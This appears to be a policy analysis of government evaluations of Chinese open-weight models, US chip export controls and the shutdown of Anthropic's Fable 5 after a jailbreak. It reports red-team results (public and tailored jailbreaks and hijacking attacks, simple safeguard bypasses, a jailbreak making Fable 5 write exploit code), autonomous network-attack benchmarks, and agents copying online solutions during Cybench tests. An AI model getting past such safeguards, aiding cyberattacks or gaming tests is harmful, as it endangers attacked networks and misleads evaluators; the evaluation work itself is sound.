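CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and placed the results on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including results from older tests. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind American models.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. V4 Pro was roughly level with the American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but did worse on some that DeepSeek had left out. On PortBench, for instance, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46%, against 63% and 79%.

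CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and published it on July 17. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. Based on release dates, it lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

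Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise reports that the model's abilities as an agent "rival those of" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI measured a much larger gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

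CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to do as an agent, with no openly malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, but attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model worked better on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models.

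The apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six needs careful interpretation. In the GLM-5.2 report, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 score within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share, and V4 Pro scores slightly higher on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months after GPT-5.

Part of the explanation could be that small differences near 100% represent large differences in odds. The GLM-5.2 comparison also used a different set of tests. It added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst, so some of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests rather than Chinese progress.

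### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23 and covered only cyber abilities.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

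The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven.

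UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. Real networks can be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had put there.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. Refusals therefore do not explain its lower cyber scores, which makes the scores better evidence of its capability.

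Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, according to NIST. CAISI published its assessment on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests, which led them to compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. If the two are about equal in this skill, GLM-5.3 lagged by around four months.

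Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside tests are useful here. Two of these also found strong cyber abilities:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
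- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

These tests support CAISI's view that GLM-5.3 was a substantial advance among open-weight models. They do not measure how far the model lags behind American models, because CAISI cannot place a doubled score or three completed attacks on its scale without many other models' results on the same tasks.

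### Which American models should CAISI compare?

The size of the gap depends on which American models CAISI includes in the comparison. CAISI based its main finding about DeepSeek in 2025 on the best model from each side, which suits officials who want to know which country leads. A company choosing a model to run on its own servers would learn more from a comparison with gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the test. On the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December 2025 table, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six and lost on the two cyber benchmarks.

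CAISI has also varied whether it includes models that the public cannot use. Its chart for V4 Pro covered publicly released models and therefore left out Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners so that they could find and fix security flaws first. The GLM-5.2 assessment included Mythos Preview, which had the highest ExploitBench score by a wide margin.

Either choice is reasonable, since unreleased models better show how far American research has got and public models show what most users can have. But officials will underestimate the gap between the two countries' best laboratories if they judge it by a lag measured against public models.

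### Private tests and public ones

Some of V4 Pro's largest deficits were on PortBench and the private part of ARC-AGI-2, where outsiders cannot check the results. A critic could suspect that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results, but outsiders have to trust it on this. CAISI also said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

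It makes sense to keep some tests private because problems and answers posted online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. When CAISI checked records of its own Cybench tests, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek models it checked, so this public test had made the American models look slightly better than they were.

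Public benchmarks are also limited because the best models now get nearly everything right on some of them. All the models scored at least 95% on the three mathematics benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, so these tests barely distinguish between them. Harder, private tests therefore account for much of the measured gap. This pattern could mean that Chinese models are weaker on long and unfamiliar tasks, but it could also reflect the particular tasks CAISI built. Publishing a sample of PortBench problems would help outsiders judge between these explanations.

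### Self-hosted models and developers' services

CAISI downloads open-weight Chinese models and runs them itself. This guarantees that it tests the published weights and that no one in China sees its questions. But people who use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own service may get extra filters or other settings. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards.

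The safeguard comparisons are uneven for the same reason. CAISI tested the American models with the outer filters that customers get, and the Chinese models without any additional filters. This is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to run a Chinese model on their own computers, but it could make the Chinese models look worse than they are for someone who uses them through an app.

Settings affect capability scores too. CAISI used a special prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. It also ran a compressed version of the model, which appears to be the one Z.ai offers its users. These choices make it less likely that CAISI understated GLM-5.2's abilities through a poor set-up. Token budgets are harder to judge, because a model that needs longer to reach the right answer may run out of tokens first. On its *GLM-5.3* page,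 Z.ai tells people who want to reproduce its results to keep reasoning effort at the maximum, and some of its tests allow very long answers.

Even CAISI's results for the same model can vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July 8 report and about 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. The difference is small compared with the American models' lead, but it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

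### What counts as the cost of a model?

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one. By May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI compared the full cost of each task, based on the developers' listed prices, rather than the price per token, because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job. It counted only the tasks that both models solved. Cost per task is closer to what a customer pays, but this comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts, and the tasks that both models can solve are likely to be the easier ones.

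For this test, CAISI compared V4 Pro only with GPT-5.4 mini, because the other American models performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. The result doesn't show how much an organisation would save by switching from an expensive American model, or what it would pay to run V4 Pro on its own hardware.

### One benchmark for Kimi K3

CAISI based Kimi K3's combined cyber score on ExploitBench alone, but used a wider range of tasks to score all the other models. ExploitBench tests a single skill, attacking one piece of browser software. A model could be bad at this but good at other kinds of hacking, and a score based only on ExploitBench would not show it.

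UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, and explained that the way the model was hosted had limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 also ranked above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models in the simulated network attack, which requires different skills. The order of the models is therefore fairly secure, but the exact size of the gaps between them is uncertain.

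The cyber results may also be a poor guide to Kimi K3's general ability. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking, and Kimi K3 could have caught up in other areas while remaining weak in this one. The test results alone cannot show that distillation took place, because a model trained without much hacking material for any other reason might have similar scores.

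### How do other estimates compare?

The best separate check on CAISI's figures comes from UK AISI, which measures how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months for June 2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The June estimate is also a comparison between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight model that month was China's GLM-5.2.

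| Chinese model and type of test | American model at a similar level | Approximate lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | 7 months | UK AISI |

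CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model on cyber tasks, which is good evidence that CAISI's result does not depend on its choice of benchmarks. The check is not completely independent, since the institutes work together and CAISI runs its tests on Inspect, a tool from UK AISI. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier on long attacks, which require many steps in a row, than on narrow tests of particular skills.

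Chinese state media give a very different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the countries' top models at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. This does not necessarily contradict a lag of several months, because the gap varies by benchmark. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only three percentage points on one mathematics benchmark but by 34 on PortBench.

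## What can the measured gap say about chip export controls?

CAISI estimated in 2026 that the leading Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the skill. American chip policy is partly meant to keep them behind. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for developing and running frontier models.

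Training such a model takes thousands of chips, so a developer with fewer or slower chips should end up with a weaker model, or the same model later. But many other things also affect the lag, so it can't show on its own how well the controls work. The officials who changed the chip rules in 2026 did not publicly rely on it.

### Four conclusions from one lag

People can draw at least four policy conclusions from a lag of eight months:

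- Chinese models are behind, so the controls work and should stay.
- Chinese models are behind, so American companies can safely sell China more chips.
- Chinese models are close, so the controls have failed and only cost American companies sales.
- Chinese models are close, so the controls leak and BIS should tighten them.

Whether eight months counts as "behind" or "close" depends on how much a lead of that size matters. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds trace the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power, and that delay could let China take the lead. They also think American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers slow down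 too.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. He and his allies see self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. They argue that such controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both companies have money at stake.

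Politicians have cited CAISI's results directly, but mostly on matters other than chip controls. Lutnick used the 2025 DeepSeek comparison to declare that "American AI dominates", Budd used CAISI's work to warn businesses about unsafe products, and Khanna quoted the Kimi K3 assessment while complaining about what CAISI leaves out. When politicians argue about chips, they tend to refer to an American lead in general. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the change would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". He cited no test result in his statement, which appears in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

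US officials have both loosened and tightened chip rules while believing that America leads. Less than four months after Lutnick's remark about dominance, BIS made it easier to sell chips to China. BIS also called the United States "the global leader" in the field when it announced the stricter November rule.

### The lag without controls

To find out what the controls achieve, officials would need to compare the lag with the one that would exist if BIS had never imposed them:

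effect of the controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

CAISI's estimate of the lag can't show how much export controls changed it, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. Suppose CAISI measures a lag of eight months. If Chinese models would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls added six months. If they would have been eight months behind anyway, the controls added nothing. The controls could even have shortened the lag from ten months to eight by forcing Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

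Tracking the lag over time adds only a little evidence about the effect of chip export controls. The lag appeared to shrink from eight months to six between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but some of that may have come from using different tests. Even a real change would be hard to attribute to chip policy, because American developers were also buying more hardware and changing their methods. The lag can also shrink because American progress slows, even if Chinese progress does not speed up.

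Model tests don't measure one of the main effects of chip controls. CAISI measures how well a model does a task, not how many copies of it a country can run. Suppose a Chinese model matched an American one on every benchmark, but Chinese companies had only a tenth as much computing power to run it as American companies had to run theirs. The Chinese companies could serve fewer customers and run fewer agents at once, and a Chinese intelligence agency could search fewer programs for flaws. The controls would be limiting what China could do with AI even though the lag was zero.

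### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the alternative explanations are about the supply of chips, and others are about how developers use those chips or which models CAISI can see. Each explanation should produce a different pattern in the results, although the patterns overlap.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in test results | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Controls limit chip supply | The lag grows as frontier models need more computing power | Computing power used to train each model |
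| Chips bought before the controls | The lag is small at first and grows as the chips age | Purchase dates and inventories |
| Smuggled chips | Some developers do better than their legal supply would allow | Shipping records and inspections of data centres |
| Computing power rented abroad | The lag grows for developers that lose access to rented chips | Cloud contracts and the customers' owners |
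| Chinese-made chips | The lag shrinks even when imports and rentals fall | Chinese production figures and chip performance |
| Distillation | Chinese models do best on skills that American models readily show their users | Account records from American developers |
| Better algorithms | Chinese models match American scores with less computing power, including on private tests | Training records and attempts to reproduce the methods |
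| Unreleased American models | The public lag shrinks while American companies hold models back, then jumps when they release them | Completion dates and scores of internal models |

Old stockpiles, smuggling and rentals are especially hard to tell apart, because all three give a developer more computing power than its recent legal purchases suggest. CAISI can learn a model's size from the weights it downloads, but not where the developer trained it or who owned the chips. These three sources of computing power call for different policies. BIS can do little about chips that a company bought legally years ago, but it can fight smuggling with inspections and penalties, and it can regulate rentals.

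CAISI is better placed to investigate unreleased American models because it has agreements to test some of them before release. It could compare Chinese models with the best ones it has seen inside American companies. A lag measured only against public models, as V4 Pro's was, can make the controls look less effective than a lag measured against the best American research.

Better algorithms can hide the effect of chip controls, so an efficient Chinese model doesn't prove that chips have stopped mattering. If a new method lets a Chinese developer train an equally good model with half the computing power, the developer can lose half its chip supply to export controls and still match what it could have trained with the old method. The controls may still hold it back, because it could have trained an even better model with the new method and all the chips.

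### The dispute over distillation

Distillation has become the most contested of these explanations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models this way on an "industrial" scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

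The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

CAISI's results do not settle whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones. Kimi K3's weak cyber scores fit the theory that it learned from American models whose filters block hacking requests. GLM-5.2 does not show the same pattern, because it lagged less on cyber tasks than overall. It could still have been distilled, since a developer can combine distillation with its own training on hacking problems.

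Account records would be much better evidence. American companies can see which accounts sent millions of similar requests, when they sent them and what answers they received. Investigators could check whether a Chinese model improved most on the skills those requests covered. They could also see whether a developer's progress slows after an American company closes that developer's accounts.

If distillation is the main reason the lag is shrinking, the smaller lag is weak evidence against chip controls, and officials would gain more from helping American companies detect and block distillation. Chips would still matter somewhat, because developers need computing power to train a new model on the copied outputs.

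### The H200 rule of January 2026

On January 15, 2026, BIS made it easier to get a licence to export Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China. It had previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions.

The chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

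Other conditions protect supply in the United States. Exports must not delay American customers' orders, and for any given product, a company may ship China at most half the computing power it has shipped to American customers. A company that had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers could therefore export up to 50,000 to China.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will secure them and list any remote users from China and several other countries. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese company could find it easier to get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

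BIS cites no model evaluation in the rule. The rule requires "independent, third-party testing" of the chips, in which an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. It restricts models only when the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must then verify that the buyer and its customers will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could require a customer to get permission before publishing an open-weight model.

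CAISI had published assessments of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking by then, but BIS didn't cite them. It justified the rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority and said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Officials may have read CAISI's reports, but the published reasoning is about hardware and supply and doesn't depend on how good Chinese models were.

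### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import American chips could rent them abroad. It could send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

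The Commerce rule on AI chip sales abroad covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from embargoed countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the targets much more narrowly, as data centres in those countries.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, either at one data centre or across several that work as a single network. Each H200 has a TPP below 21,000, so it would take more than 570 to reach the threshold. The control also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips. Existing providers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it did not consider them as serious a threat.

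BIS also began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

In its summary and opening explanation, BIS warns that Chinese companies could use this computing power to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It cites no model evaluation there. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could attack poorly defended company networks. This finding is directly relevant to the danger of Chinese models, though not to whether Moonshot AI used rented chips. BIS could have cited it to support the need for a rule, but would still have needed evidence about data centres to decide what the rule should cover.

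The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Being in the same department as BIS was less of an advantage for CAISI because the people who wrote this rule worked elsewhere.

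A scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspected of supplying restricted chips to China, created the immediate pressure for the rule. Huang briefly lost his job over it. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But work on the rule had begun earlier. By late August, The Information had reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* that a small group of officials was preparing it. The scandal may therefore explain when BIS issued the rule, but not why officials first wanted one.

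### Megaspeed and the Entity List

On November 23, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS will normally refuse licences to send them anything covered by US export rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments made the decision.

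BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or would do so in future. It did not say they had already done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Another of the companies, Apex, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and plans to contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

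The evidence came from an investigation into customers and shipments. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed its chief executive.

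Unlike tests of Chinese models, this kind of evidence can show where chips went, but it did not lead to quick action. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If those reports are right, a lack of information about Chinese AI did not cause the delay.

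BIS also delayed a control that month. In September 2025 it had issued a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the new date but no reason for it. The remote-access rule took effect ten days after the extension. A lag estimate could hardly explain why BIS delayed one control and introduced another so soon afterward.

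### Rhodium's scenarios for the compute gap

Rhodium Group's estimates are more directly relevant to chip policy because they concern computing power, which the controls are meant to limit. Goujon and Reynolds compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies and project how the ratio would change under two policies.

Under a "transactional" policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud providers. Under a strict policy, the government would enforce the limits on remote access, fight smuggling and roll back H200 export licences. The results for 2030 also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

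| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap in 2030 is more than three times as large under the strict policy as under the transactional one if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but less than twice as large if production grows quickly. Chinese production could therefore affect the gap as much as American rules by then.

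Suppose, following Huang's argument, that strict controls cause China to expand chip production quickly, while access to American chips keeps Chinese production low. Both the strict and transactional policies would then lead to a fivefold gap in 2030, but the strict policy would produce a much larger gap in 2027. That difference matters much more to people who expect self-improving AI within a few years than to those who expect gradual progress.

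These scenarios are not forecasts of what the government will do. Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the administration from committing to either. A ratio of computing power also doesn't translate directly into months of lag. A country with twelve times as much computing power will not necessarily have models twelve times as good, since developers use some of it to serve customers and may use the rest inefficiently. Model tests could help estimate how much capability the extra computing power adds.

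### The February 2027 deadline

The remote-access rule gives officials a chance to combine the two kinds of evidence. After the deadline, Chinese developers that relied on rented American chips should lose more computing power than those that trained mainly on their own. If CAISI keeps testing both groups on the same benchmarks, it can compare how their lags change:

effect of the rule ≈ change in lag for renters − change in lag for other developers

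Suppose both groups start seven months behind, and a year later the renters are ten months behind and the others eight. The renters' lag grew by three months and the others' by one, so the rule would account for about two months of the renters' increase. Subtracting the others' increase removes some effects that both groups share, such as faster American progress.

To do this, CAISI would need to know which developers rented chips and how many. BIS will get some of that information from licence applications, and American cloud providers hold more in their customer records. Officials would also have to wait, because developers may release models in 2027 that they finished training before the deadline.

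The comparison could still mislead. China has only a few leading developers, so one unusually good model could change a group's average. Renters might switch to smuggled chips, Chinese chips or licensed H200s, which would hide part of the effect of losing remote access. They might also get licences to keep renting. Officials would therefore need to track each developer's total computing power, including any replacements.

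## How did a safeguard test lead to export controls on two American models?

Test results had little visible influence on the chip rules of 2026, but in June a single result led to export controls on two American models. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

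The finding came from a private company, and senior officials heard about it by telephone rather than through any of the channels the government had set up for test results.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic had shared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with selected partners through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began in April 2026 with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 more.

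On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request or answer looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. This "safety margin" annoyed some users, but it let someone get slightly past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous.

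Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its restrictions. A jailbreak that removed every restriction would therefore give the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities, while one that only entered the safety margin would give them almost nothing new. Officials and Anthropic later disagreed about which kind Amazon had found.

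Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks.

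The government also knew the release was coming. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic previewed the model for officials and worked with them to reduce the risks. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection.

### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

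Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. After its researchers found the jailbreak, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan report. Jassy then mentioned the problem on a call with the White House that had been scheduled to discuss something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

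Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later played down Jassy's warning. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for foreign nationals to access the models, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

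Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The shutdown also affected the government's own security work. According to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

### What did the jailbreak achieve?

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

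Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart and had only allowed "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

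This is an argument about uplift. If an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak, jailbreaking Fable 5 adds little. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but others agreed with the main point. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

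The comparison shows how dangerous Amazon's results were, but it doesn't show what a more determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 with the same method or a more dangerous one. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking more dangerous abilities would soon follow. Weaker models could match Amazon's results, but that doesn't rule out such jailbreaks. The earlier testing is better evidence against them, because testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

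Officials also made the much stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, Haiku 4.5 should not have been able to match the results. The other companies might have found something Anthropic had not seen, but the officials gave no example. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

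The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. Most accounts of its behavior come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios or Fox Business, but public comments by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, appear in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the jailbreak? | Yes, according to Sacks. An official called the company's response reckless. | No. It never refused, and the first call gave no details of the problem. |
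| How much time did it have? | Officials spent hours on Friday asking it to withdraw the model. | The government called at 1 p.m. and set a 90-minute deadline. |
| Could officials reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat. | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |
| What had the two sides agreed before the release? | Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. | The government knew the release date and did not object. |

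Anthropic's description became somewhat less reassuring. On June 12 it wrote of a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it also mentioned the code for exploiting a flaw and called the behaviour a "borderline case" for its safeguards. It maintained its main claim that weaker models could do the same.

### What did outside experts think?

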